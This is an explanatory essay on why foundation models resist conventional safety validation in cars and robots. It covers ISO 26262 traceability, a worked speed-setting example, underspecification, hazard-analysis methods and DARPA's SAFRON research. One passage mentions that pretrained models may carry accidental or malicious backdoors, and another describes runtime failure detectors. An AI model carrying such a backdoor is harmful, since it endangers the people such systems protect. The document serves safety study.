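# Foundation models in safety-critical systems: validating behaviour that was never specified

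## What safety engineers expect of a component, and what a foundation model is

A safety-critical system is one whose misbehaviour can injure or kill people, such as a car's brakes, an infusion pump or the flight controls of an airliner. Engineers assemble these systems from components. Before building each component, they write a specification of what it must do for each kind of input, and they later check the component against it. A foundation model is a different kind of component, a large neural network that its makers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks, including some they never planned for. Multimodal foundation models take in images as well as text (some also take sound or video), which makes them attractive to developers of vehicles, robots and medical software.

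How far the established checks apply to such a model depends on what they involve. An ordinary braking system illustrates them well.

### From hazard to test in a braking controller

In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) worked out safety requirements for a typical car's brakes on behalf of NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They followed the first phase of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. The system they assessed includes antilock braking, an electronic function that briefly releases the brake pressure at a wheel that starts to slip, so the tyre grips again and the driver can still steer.

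They started from the whole vehicle and listed nine hazards. One is insufficient deceleration: the car slows less than it should. Analysts rank each hazard on three judgements, namely how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm. Each judgement gets a class number, and the standard's table in effect adds them up. A total of ten gives the strictest rank, D. Nine gives C, eight B and seven A, and anything lower calls only for ordinary quality management. Insufficient deceleration came out at D. (The ranking is less mechanical than it looks: for another hazard, unintended propulsion, two analysts scored the same scenario differently and never reached agreement.)

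The rank passes to a safety goal, in this case "Prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions". That goal is too general to build from, so Becker and colleagues asked how the system could violate it. They considered what would happen if each command from the controller or the driver came too early, came too late, lasted too long and so on, and found 159 unsafe commands. In one of them, a wheel slips while the driver is braking. The controller correctly reduces the pressure at that wheel but keeps reducing it after the wheel has regained its grip, so the car brakes less than the driver asked. They then looked for causes of the unsafe commands and found 722 across the whole system. For this command, either a short circuit inside the wheel-speed sensor or a control program that repeats its last command until new data arrives would be enough.

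From the causes they derived 198 requirements, 91 of them for the control module. Two are directly relevant to this case. The antilock function must control the pressure at the correct time, for the correct duration and with the correct magnitude. It must also check that its sensor inputs are plausible. If a fault makes that check impossible, the system must switch antilock braking off within a set time and show the driver an amber warning.

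Becker and colleagues stop before design and leave the manufacturer to set the time limit, noting that such limits are typically around 150 to 250 milliseconds. If a manufacturer picks 200, the specification can state that when no plausible wheel-speed reading arrives for 200 milliseconds, the controller switches antilock braking off, leaves the hydraulic brakes working and lights the amber lamp. The code needs only a timer, a comparison and a few instructions, and a reviewer can point to the lines that implement the requirement.

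To test the system against the hazard, a driver brakes hard at 100 to 130 km/h on a moderate bend while engineers short-circuit the wheel-speed sensor or swap the left and right sensor connections. The system passes if it detects the fault, still delivers an appropriate brake force, moves to a safe state (for example, antilock off) and alerts the driver. Becker and colleagues wrote 11 test scenarios, which they describe as a small fraction of what might be necessary.

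Engineers call the recorded links between these steps traceability. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires managers of the more critical software projects to keep links in both directions between hazards, requirements, design, code and tests. An assessor can then start at insufficient deceleration and follow the links to the requirement, the lines of code and the test. An empty cell in the table means that nobody tested a requirement. Tracing backward from the code can reveal what NASA calls an orphan, which is code with no parent in the design and so a function that perhaps nobody asked for. Avionics engineers check for this thoroughly under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, by running tests derived from the requirements and looking for code that those tests never invoke. Romanski describes this method in Electronic Design's *George Romanski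 of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. The links also show which code and tests are affected when a requirement changes.

### Hazards, failures and faults in software

The trace is only as good as the list of hazards at its top. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some foreseeable circumstances, and the circumstances matter as much as the state. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and looks at software only in its role within a particular aircraft. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) uses a narrower idea of hazard, limited to those caused by malfunctioning electronics. Risk is a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the standard's definition as quoted on the course page *ISO 26262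 용어*. A failure, in plain terms, is the event in which a component stops doing what its designers intended, and a hazard can arise without one.

Verification checks whether a component meets its specification, while validation checks whether the system is safe and fit for real-world use, whether or not the specification was right. The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) makes a similar distinction for medical devices, and includes in validation confirming that the specifications fit users' needs and the intended use. (FDA has since superseded only the section on production and quality-system software.) The guidance also states that nobody can complete software validation without an established requirements specification, which is a problem for a component that has none.

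In aviation, at least, problems in practice come from validation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. So industry already does verification well, and it is also the best-documented part of the process. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all the failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards. Their typical case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not properly address what a fault in a single angle sensor could do.

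Components fail in two ways. The first is random hardware failure, such as a worn hose or a cracked solder joint. According to Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, defines this as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. Morgan finds the definition incomplete and gives the example of stray photons that corrupt a bit in memory. Engineers can count how often a type of part fails, estimate a failure rate, and fit a spare.

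Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program behaves exactly like the original. FDA observes that the vast majority of software problems go back to errors in design and development. It attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and in 192 of those the defect was introduced by changes made after the software's release. Engineers therefore class software faults as systematic. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines a *systematic failure* (2014) as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate. The cause may arise well before any code is written, since the notes to the definition, which Ladkin quotes in *Systematic and random error in systems*, include human error in the safety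 requirements.

A systematic fault can still look random. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives "some particular combination of inputs" as one trigger, and nobody can predict when that combination will occur on the road. But the program does the same thing each time it receives those inputs, and so will a spare computer running the same program. Standards therefore address software faults by requiring discipline in how people specify, write and check the code, and they require more of it as the rank rises from A to D.

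The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather, patients or tasks, in which a system is meant to work. For brakes, it includes wherever a driver takes the car. Becker and colleagues could attempt to cover such a wide domain because they left the hardest part, judging the scene, to the driver. They assumed a competent driver and considered only whether the driver perceives a need to brake, since the conditions that might lead to that conclusion were too many to combine. They also left out visibility, reasoning that braking had already begun. A developer might now give the task of judging the scene to a foundation model.

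### Pretraining, tuning and prompting

A foundation model gets its behaviour in stages. The first, pretraining, uses most of the data. The developer collects an enormous quantity of text and images and sets up a network, typically with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Images go through a vision encoder, a part of the network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. In many designs, a "bridge" network then aligns these lists with the ones that represent words, as *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes.

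The training task is usually prediction. Given a picture *v* and the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters θ so as to lower

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next. If the caption of a photograph runs "a wet road at dusk", the sum grows whenever the network gives "wet" a low probability. Repeated over billions of examples, this leaves the network able to describe roads it has never processed before. At no point does anyone write down what a wet road implies for a car's speed. (Recipes vary. Many developers train the vision encoder and the language part separately and join them later.)

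Tuning continues training on smaller, more deliberately chosen data. The developer may supply examples of good answers, have people compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the ones they prefer, or reward the model automatically for getting a task right. Tuning often alters the same parameters that pretraining set, so an adjustment for one task can change the model's behaviour on another.

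Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The developer or user writes instructions into the input, so the same network can caption holiday photographs under one prompt and estimate a safe speed under another. Rewording the prompt can change the answer. The answer can also vary by chance, because the network outputs probabilities and the software around it often samples the next token from them, unless the developer turns sampling off. With sampling off, the model's errors are systematic in the dictionary's sense, because they follow from the parameters and the input and persist until somebody changes the model, the prompt or the system around it.

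### What the model does in the system

Hu and colleagues write a driving model as a = H(F(x | θ)), where x is the input (camera images, an instruction in words, the car's speed), F is the vision-language network with parameters θ, and H is a final stage that turns the network's internal numbers into an action a. They consider only driving, but with a different final stage the formula also describes reasonably well the jobs a foundation model can do in other systems.

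A foundation model's most restricted use is as an encoder. The developer keeps the part of the network that turns an image into numbers, adds a small final layer, and fine-tunes the result on labelled examples so that it returns one of a fixed set of answers, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. An engineer can list every possible output in advance, but not every image that will produce each one.

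A model can also advise people or serve as a conversational front end to other software. For example, it might summarise a patient's record or answer a technician's questions about an alarm. The output is free text, so nobody can list every possible output, and safety depends partly on whether the reader notices mistakes.

Other models choose actions themselves. In a vehicle these are vision-language-action models, which may output a series of points for the car to pass through or direct settings for steering, throttle and brake. Hu and colleagues distinguish models that produce the action directly from "dual systems", in which the model gives guidance and a conventional planner turns it into movement. They favour dual systems for their interpretability and because the planner can enforce physical limits and safety constraints. That is a real advantage, but the planner can enforce only the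 constraints it was given, and the model's guidance may be wrong without violating any of them.

### The running example: a model that sets speed and distance

The running example is a simple dual system, and all its numbers are invented. A carmaker licenses a vision-language model from another company. It tunes the model on 40,000 road scenes for which experienced drivers have written down a suitable speed and following distance, and it adds a fixed prompt that asks for a maximum speed and a following distance. Once a second, the model receives the latest images from the front cameras and returns these two values. It might return 50 km/h and 30 metres on a dry suburban street, and 40 km/h and 40 metres on the same street after rain.

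A conventional vehicle controller steers, accelerates and brakes within the two limits. Engineers have specified, coded and tested it in the same way as the brakes. The model has no access to the steering or the pedals, but no person reviews its numbers before the controller applies them, so it belongs with the models that choose actions. The operational design domain is paved public roads with speed limits up to 80 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, without snow or ice.

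Now suppose the car approaches roadworks where a temporary 30 km/h sign is half hidden behind a parked van, and the model returns 70. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. Braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 27 metres from 70. A worker steps out 20 metres ahead and the car hits them, even though the sensors and brakes work and the controller has kept the car below its maximum speed, as specified. An assessor can trace the collision back to the number 70, but not to a requirement or line of code that produced it, because the number came from the model's parameters, the prompt and the image.

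## Why a pretrained model's behaviour cannot be traced to a specification

The braking engineers could trace insufficient deceleration to a timer and a comparison because the specification said what the controller must do when a sensor reading goes missing. The speed model has no such requirement for a roadworks sign half hidden by a van. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that the British safety consultancy prepared for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains why engineers usually cannot fill such gaps by writing down everything the model must do.

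### The training data as the specification

Conventional assurance assumes a complete specification, but developers tend to use AI for tasks that lack one. Some of these tasks require judgement, such as deciding how fast a car should pass a school at four in the afternoon, so competent people may disagree about the answer. In others, such as tuning a complex industrial process, a best answer may exist but nobody knows it beforehand. Adelard adds that if engineers had a deterministic way to work out the right behaviour for every input, they could probably program it directly without AI.

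This argument applies only to complete descriptions. An engineer who cannot state the right speed for every street can still require that a vehicle never exceed 80 km/h, and can check this without knowing the right speed. But a vehicle passing roadworks at 70 km/h would pass the check even though it is going too fast.

In practice, developers state the requirement at a high level, for example "identify humans in an image", and then collect examples with the desired answers. The examples determine what the model does, so Adelard concludes that the training data is the specification. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports that specialists at a research meeting in Japan in March 2026 discussed the growing burden of treating data as a "de facto specification", since a deployed system's behaviour can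 shift with its data and surroundings even when nobody has changed the code.

Training data makes a poor specification. Each of the carmaker's 40,000 road scenes pairs a picture with a speed and a distance, but does not include the reason for them. The driver who wrote 40 km/h may have been thinking of the wet road, the bend or the cyclist. Each example also covers only one situation, rather than a whole class as a written requirement does, and the training procedure determines how the model extends it to the rest. The examples may also conflict with what the designers intended. Suppose they want the car to slow down at roadworks, but most of the roadworks in the scenes are deserted at night and the drivers wrote 50. The model will tend to return 50 as well.

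In the traceability table from the braking project, the carmaker can fill in a hazard (driving too fast past workers), a broad requirement and a few tests, but the "code" entry in every row would be the entire network. Adelard finds that the AI component lacks the usual process of deriving detailed requirements and tracing them into the implementation, so much of the checking that depends on that process cannot be done. Tracing backward from the network to the requirements is no better, because NASA's term "orphan", for code with no parent in the design, fits nearly everything the model learned in pretraining. For example, the speed model can probably name dog breeds, which no requirement covers.

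The word "fault" fits a pretrained model poorly because it implies a departure from an engineered design. Adelard prefers "error", meaning any behaviour that does not meet the design intent. In principle these errors are systematic, like those of other software, but since nobody can describe the inputs that trigger them, Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random. The drawback is that many of the established methods for random failures rely on tracing a system's failure to the failure of a particular part.

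### Why correcting one error changes other answers

A developer who corrects a neural network also has no trace showing which code and tests the change affects. The developer makes the correction by training the network further, which adjusts parameters that it uses for every input.

A little calculus shows how the effect spreads. Let f(x) be the speed that the model returns for scene x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of numbers that records how much this speed would change if each parameter rose slightly. To correct scene x₀, where the right speed is y₀, the developer takes a small training step of size η. For the usual squared-error measure, the speed for any other scene x then changes by approximately

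Δf(x) ≈ − η (f(x₀) − y₀) ∇f(x) · ∇f(x₀).

The change is zero only if the two lists are at right angles, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. This is generally not the case for scenes that the network processes in at all similar ways. Training works for the same reason, because a correction at one set of roadworks carries over to others. The developer wants only some of these effects, but has no direct way to choose which ones occur.

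A simplified driving model might have only two adjustable numbers, one added to its speed when traffic cones are in view and the other when a parked van is. In a roadworks scene with both, the model returns 70 when the temporary limit is 30. Training on that scene lowers both numbers equally, by 20 each, which corrects the speed. But an ordinary street with a parked van and no cones now gets 30 instead of 50. After customers complain that the car is too slow, the developer trains the model to return 50 on that street. This raises the second number by 20, so the speed in the roadworks scene also rises to 50. Training on both scenes together would have given the right speed in each by lowering the first number by 40 and leaving the second unchanged. However, the developer can include only scenes that somebody thought of.

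With billions of parameters, the interactions are far harder to follow. Adelard judges that predicting the effect of a modification is currently infeasible for all but the simplest models, and that modifications are likely to introduce new errors. Developers therefore have to repeat all the testing after each change, and usually all the training. Changes were already a problem in conventional software, as the FDA's recall figures show, even though engineers could see which lines they had altered.

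Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, found a similar trade-off. They tuned a vision-language model to phrase instructions for a simulated robot arm, using videos of the robot with a description of each step. Compared with the untuned baseline, this first round of tuning raised the success rate in the surroundings they had trained for and lowered it in others. The result shows that tuning can improve performance in the conditions a developer targets while worsening it elsewhere, but it is only indirect evidence about correcting a single error, because they were trying to improve performance generally.

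### What foundation models add to the problem

Everything so far also applies to a narrow network, such as one that a company trains from scratch to read speed-limit signs. But the company chooses every training image and has people label each one for that task. The input is always a cropped photograph of a sign, and the output is one of perhaps a dozen numbers. The company can therefore read the network's de facto specification in full, even if it cannot predict exactly what the network will learn from it.

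The carmaker can inspect only the last part of the speed model's training data, the 40,000 scenes it chose itself. Another company chose the billions of pictures and sentences used before that, and trained the network on them to predict the next token, an objective that includes nothing about stopping distances. If the model returns a sensible speed for a street unlike any in the 40,000 scenes, it is relying on what it learned in pretraining, and the carmaker has no record of what that was. Adelard notes that pretrained models often come without records of where their code or training data came from, so they may contain accidental or malicious backdoors that cause wrong behaviour in specific circumstances. It still accepts that better performance may outweigh this risk, especially in lower-hazard uses, provided the supplier discloses enough about the data to show that it is relevant.

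Classical robot safety often assumes constraints that engineers can fix in advance, such as a boundary the arm must not cross. According to *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), robots driven by foundation models work in open-ended surroundings where hazards depend on context and specifications change over time. For example, a knife on a kitchen counter becomes a hazard if somebody asks the robot to pass it to a child.

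When people give the instructions, the wording matters too. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions about pictures from Korean online communities, paired each with a version that spelled out what the person meant, and tested 45 vision-language models on both. Spelling out the question raised scores by 8 to 22 points, with the picture and the intention unchanged. The strongest models they mention, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. Jeong and colleagues found that robots can behave drastically differently when given instructions with much the same meaning. A robot that fails to "put the bowls away" may succeed when the user rephrases the instruction, but it is hard to predict which phrasing will work. The carmaker's fixed prompt avoids some of this, but the problem would return if an engineer reworded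 the prompt.

The speed model also uses one network to recognise signs, judge how wet the road is, predict what pedestrians will do and turn all this into two numbers. In a conventional design, these tasks would have separate components with separate specifications, and a team could replace the sign reader without changing the rest. Here the tasks share parameters, so a correction to one also affects the others.

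A narrow sign reader can be wrong only by picking the wrong number from its list, whereas a generative model can make false statements in fluent, confident prose. Adelard says that developers cannot generally eradicate such "hallucinations" from language models and must design the wider system to detect and correct them. The equivalent in robotics is a plan that is linguistically and logically sound but could lead to dangerous or physically impossible situations. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, says these models very commonly produce such plans, mainly because most of the models leave out quantities such as friction and motor limits.

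Finally, a model may give different answers to the same input. Many developers leave sampling on, which varies the output. With sampling off, Adelard is roughly right that AI components, like any software, consistently give the same output for the same input. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's o3 on the same test of visual illusions and anomalies. The model's score ranged from 30.8% to 40.2% in one category, but only from 91.4% to 93.2% in another. So the variation may be larger where a model is less reliable, which is where an assessor would most want a repeatable result.

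### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A developer who cannot trace a model's behaviour to a specification can still test the model on examples held back from training, but the results are a limited guide to how it will behave in use. D'Amour et al. (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed why with examples from vision, medical imaging, language and other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. The data and the procedure do not determine which of these models the developer gets, and the models may behave differently from one another in use.

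Suppose nearly every roadworks scene among the 40,000 has both orange cones and a temporary sign. One model could learn to rely on the cones and another on the sign, and the two would get the same score on held-back scenes, which also have cones and a sign. They would behave differently on a road where a van hides the sign and the cones are still on the lorry. In a medical example from Adelard, a model that should find anomalies in X-rays instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that most positive cases came from. A test on more images from the same hospitals would not reveal this.

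In the best-known experiment, from 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance details of training such as the starting values of the parameters. *Facing failure to generalize*, a summary of the work, reports that the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) on ImageNet's own test photos and 0.024 (2.4 percentage points) on corrupted versions that people could still recognise. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about half a point apart on the clean photos and about 11 points apart on the corrupted ones. A copy's score on one set did not correlate with its score on the other, so picking the best copy on the ordinary test would not have helped a developer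 find the one that was most accurate on corrupted photos.

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large multimodal model 50 times, and the closest recent evidence is weaker. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on clean and degraded pictures. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, scored almost the same on the clean pictures, at 90.2% and 90.7%. On the degraded pictures, the smaller model's errors were 70.8% of a reference model's, and the larger model's were 62.9%. The gap was wider with blur, which a wet camera lens might cause, at 70.6% against 58.7%. Two models half a point apart on clean pictures can therefore differ noticeably in poor conditions. But these models differ in size, so the results don't show that the same training procedure can produce different behaviour by chance, and the larger model was slightly ahead on both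 measures.

### Human operators and incomplete requirements

One could object that carmakers have always relied on the driver, a component without a specification. Becker and colleagues assumed a competent driver. An examiner watches a candidate drive for less than an hour and, as with a model, could not list what that person will do for each kind of input. If that is good enough for people, it seems inconsistent to demand more of a model.

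A missing specification need not rule a component out. But a short driving test is informative only because the examiner already knows which abilities go together in people. Someone who slows down sensibly for a half-hidden sign will very likely also slow down for fog, and would not mistake a picture of a road on the back of a lorry for the road itself. Nobody has established that abilities go together in the same way in a foundation model. Adelard warns that fluent output nevertheless leads designers and users to believe that a system understands the domain, and then to use it for purposes for which nobody has assured it.

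The other difference from human drivers is that many cars can run copies of the same model. If one driver in a thousand would misread a particular sign and 10,000 drivers pass it, about ten will misread it. If 10,000 cars run the same model, and that model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong about the sign, the average is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance that no car misreads the sign and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 do. Light and viewing angle vary from car to car, so a real fleet would fall somewhere between the human drivers and these identical cars. Adelard makes this point about spreading a task over many identical AI systems. Training each copy slightly differently might help, but the effect is unpredictable, and it would not help much against a shared cause such as wrong training data. The maker of a fleet can correct every copy overnight, which nobody can do with drivers,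 but the correction may have side effects that every car will also get.

This is largely the old problem of incomplete requirements. The 737 MAX had a specification, but its requirements missed the hazard, which is a good reason not to idealise conventional practice. Adelard lists wrong or misunderstood requirements as a source of unexpected behaviour in AI, separate from the sources that come from the data.

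Engineers can do less about a gap in the requirements when the system is a pretrained model. With ordinary software, a reviewer who notices that the requirements omit a case can read the code to see what the program will do. The team can then add the missing requirement, write code that implements it, and show that the code does so. The carmaker could add "slow down at half-hidden roadworks signs" to the speed model's requirements today, but it would still have no way to show that the parameters comply, even if the requirements were complete.

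Programmers also sometimes notice a gap and ask about it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined whether language models that write code show any similar sign that a task description is incomplete. (This is what "underspecification" means in that paper; D'Amour and colleagues use the word in a different sense.) When models were given the same task repeatedly, their programs disagreed more if the task was ambiguous, by a factor of 2.79 on average. But in one set of incomplete tasks, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model. In those cases the model had settled on one reading, and nothing in its answers showed that others were possible. These were text tasks, and it is an open question whether models that control vehicles or robots also fill gaps without showing it.

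### DARPA's SAFRON programme

In early October 2024, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, asked for new ideas on the problem, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2024) reported. According to its call, *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, engineers design existing autonomous systems for particular applications and narrow conditions, whereas robots with foundation models take instructions in plain language and attempt tasks they were never trained for in unmapped places. DARPA asked how far anyone can give assurance that such robots will behave only as directed and intended.

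DARPA considered existing methods inadequate. Formal verifiers, programs that prove mathematically that a network's outputs stay within stated bounds, had worked in narrow cases but did not scale to large models. Training methods meant to make models behave well were not very robust, and no method dealt with the complex situations a robot might meet in the open. Scale is still an obstacle. According to Zheng and colleagues, one speaker at the 2026 meeting in Japan said current verifiers could handle models of up to around 100 million parameters, and the participants regarded full verification of general-purpose models as a "grand challenge". Even a verifier that could handle larger models would not be enough for the speed model, because it would need a precise description of the inputs for which the property must hold, and nobody can define "roadworks ahead" in terms of pixels.

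The awards are small: each provides $100,000 to $300,000 for up to 12 months, enough for roughly one person's work for a year. DARPA also invited negative results, such as a proof that every robot of a certain type has some short instruction that will always elicit a given behaviour. The call closed in January 2025, and DARPA lists the topic as active.

The instruction-phrasing experiment by Jeong and colleagues is relevant to DARPA's question because they sought a guarantee for a robot that takes instructions in plain language. They left the robot's own model unchanged and searched for wordings that made it succeed. For each task, a language model generated 16 variants of a sequence of instructions, the robot tried them, and a second model learned to produce the kind that worked. In familiar surroundings, this improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real robot arm. Because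 rewording can also do harm, they trained a predictor of whether it would help, and the system rewords only when the predictor's score passes a threshold. They calibrated the threshold on cases where rewording had worsened performance, so that only a chosen fraction α of them would pass. This guarantees that when rewording would do harm, the system uses it with probability at most α, provided the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the situations the robot later meets.

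The method needs a search because the researchers had to run the robot to find out what a sentence does, whereas an engineer can read what a command to the brake controller does.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) used SAFRON funding for a different task, detecting during a run that the robot is about to fail. A small added network estimates the risk at each moment from the model's internal numbers, and the system raises a flag when the estimate crosses a threshold. Such detectors become unreliable when the scene is cluttered, the light changes or the user rewords the instruction. The researchers therefore added runs with extra objects, new backgrounds and paraphrased instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. They scored the detector with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed failures and false alarms. On a real robot arm, F1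 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one robot model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

These improve on the previous method, but the first improvement is less impressive than it looks. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 on the same runs, because so many of them failed. Before tuning, that robot model had not succeeded once in preliminary trials. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that detection may still degrade under changes they did not include, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions shift arbitrarily. Both teams' assurances therefore depend on sampling the conditions of use beforehand, whereas DARPA asked about robots in places where nobody can do that.

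## Hazard analysis when functions and failures cannot be listed

Engineers usually look for hazards before they have anything to test, so each established method starts from a list they can write in advance. Depending on the method, the list contains the system's functions, its parts, the intended value of each quantity, or the commands one controller sends to another. A foundation model makes some of these lists impossible to write and barely affects others.

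### Risk assessment under ISO 26262

Becker and colleagues ranked brake hazards from A to D in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the first analysis in the ISO 26262 process. Analysts start with a list of the vehicle's functions and work out how each could malfunction. They combine the malfunctions with driving situations and rate the resulting events for severity, exposure and controllability. They then give each event a rank and set a safety goal for the events that matter.

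For the whole car, this works even when the car includes the speed model. The model sets two numbers, and each can be too high or too low. Suppose the maximum speed is too high at roadworks. A worker could die (severity 3), drivers pass roadworks fairly often (exposure 3), and nobody has much time to react (controllability 3). These scores add up to nine, which gives rank C. The analysts can write a safety goal about stopping before the car reaches people without knowing anything about the model.

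They run into a problem when they pass this goal down to the component, because ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and the model that returned 70 did not violate anything its designers had specified. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) note that the standard cannot account for faults that arise when a component fails to understand its surroundings. They also cite an assessment by Salay and colleagues in which about 40% of the standard's software safety methods did not apply to machine learning.

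If the model's job is open-ended, its functions cannot all be listed. Suppose the carmaker let passengers talk to the speed model. "Catch up with that taxi" and "drive as if there were a cake on the back seat" would each in effect be a new function that could fail in its own ways. The analysts could list a single function, "follows instructions", but the corresponding malfunction, "follows them badly", would be too vague to help them find hazards.

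### Failure modes, fault trees and guide words

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the components up to the system. As *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it, analysts consider the failures of every component and predict their impact on the system. A wheel-speed sensor might give no signal, a frozen signal or a noisy one, and an engineer can work out how each would affect the antilock brakes. The resulting table lists failures and their effects, often with failure rates, and shows where a backup component or an extra check is worth having.

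The speed model's parts are its parameters, and no single parameter has its own failure mode. An analyst could give the whole model one row in the table, with the failure "returns a wrong speed" and effects ranging from none to a death. To add detail, people have used failures observed elsewhere. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen of them into reasoning failures, input and context failures, and system and operational failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links failure modes to typical causes, observable signals and engineering controls.

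Such lists are useful as reminders. A carmaker that reads "context loss" may think to check what happens when a sign leaves the camera's view. But nobody can show that a list of past failures is complete, and an engineer cannot tell from the entry "hallucination" which street will cause one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also points out that each cause contributes to failures at more than one level of the system, so the causes are hard to set out in rows as in a hardware table.

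Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to any use of FMEA and fault trees for AI. She argues that engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose parts have known functions and measured rates of random failure. A model's failures are systematic, and measuring them as if they were random does not reveal the design problem behind them. FMEA also focuses on parts, so analysts miss failures that emerge only from the whole system.

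Khlaaf is right about the model itself. Adelard's advice to treat a model's errors as random serves a different purpose, since counting errors can show how often a model is wrong, while Khlaaf wants to find out why. Her objection is weaker as a reason to drop the methods entirely, because the speed model depends on cameras and a computer that fail like any other hardware, and she accepts FMEA for component defects within a broader analysis. The field has not dropped them either. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) includes FMEA and fault trees among its recommended methods for AI models.

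In a fault tree, engineers put one undesired event at the top and break it down into causes. They join the causes with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough, and continue until they reach basic failures with known probabilities. The finished tree shows which combinations of failures produce the event and, if the basic failures are independent, lets engineers calculate its probability. For example, if two sensors fail independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million.

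In the tree for the collision at the roadworks, one branch would lead to "car too fast to stop" and then to "model returned 70", where it would end because there is no more basic failure beneath it. Abbaspour and colleagues drew a similar tree for a different driving feature. Their causes included a latent learning problem, which is probably as specific as such a branch can be. If a second model were added, the two models' failure probabilities could not simply be multiplied, because models that learned from similar pictures are likely to share errors.

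A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) requires the intended value of each quantity in a process. A team combines each quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, with a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". For "reverse flow", the team looks for causes and consequences. The output is a table of deviations.

HAZOP suits the speed model fairly well because the model's outputs are quantities, so a team can easily discuss "more speed" or "less distance". But "more" means more than the designers intended, and for most streets they never had a particular number in mind. The team can therefore say what would happen if the limit were too high, but not when it is too high. With free text, such as a summary of a patient's record, most of the guide words lose their meaning, and the one that still applies, "other than", covers every possible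 mistake.

Leveson, an MIT engineer and longtime critic of FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, observes that all three are at least 40 years old and are based on the assumption that component failures cause accidents. That assumption does not fit the roadworks case, in which no component failed in the ordinary sense.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for such cases, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). These can be in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of its electronics. The speed model arguably has both kinds, since nobody specified a speed for a half-hidden sign and the model performed badly on one. The van that hid the sign is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into a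 hazard.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm used the standard to show that a component rated as not safety-relevant can still create a hazard. Their example is hands-off driving, a feature that lets the driver release the wheel on suitable motorways. In a HARA, they rated mistaken activation of the feature on a road close to a motorway as 2 for severity, 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability. The total of six is too low for even the lowest rank. They describe the event in their table as "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

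They then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448. In their scenario, an AI perception component wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The severity and controllability ratings are the same as before, but this analysis has no exposure rating to lower the total. Because both ratings are above zero, the standard calls for an assessment of the remaining risk.

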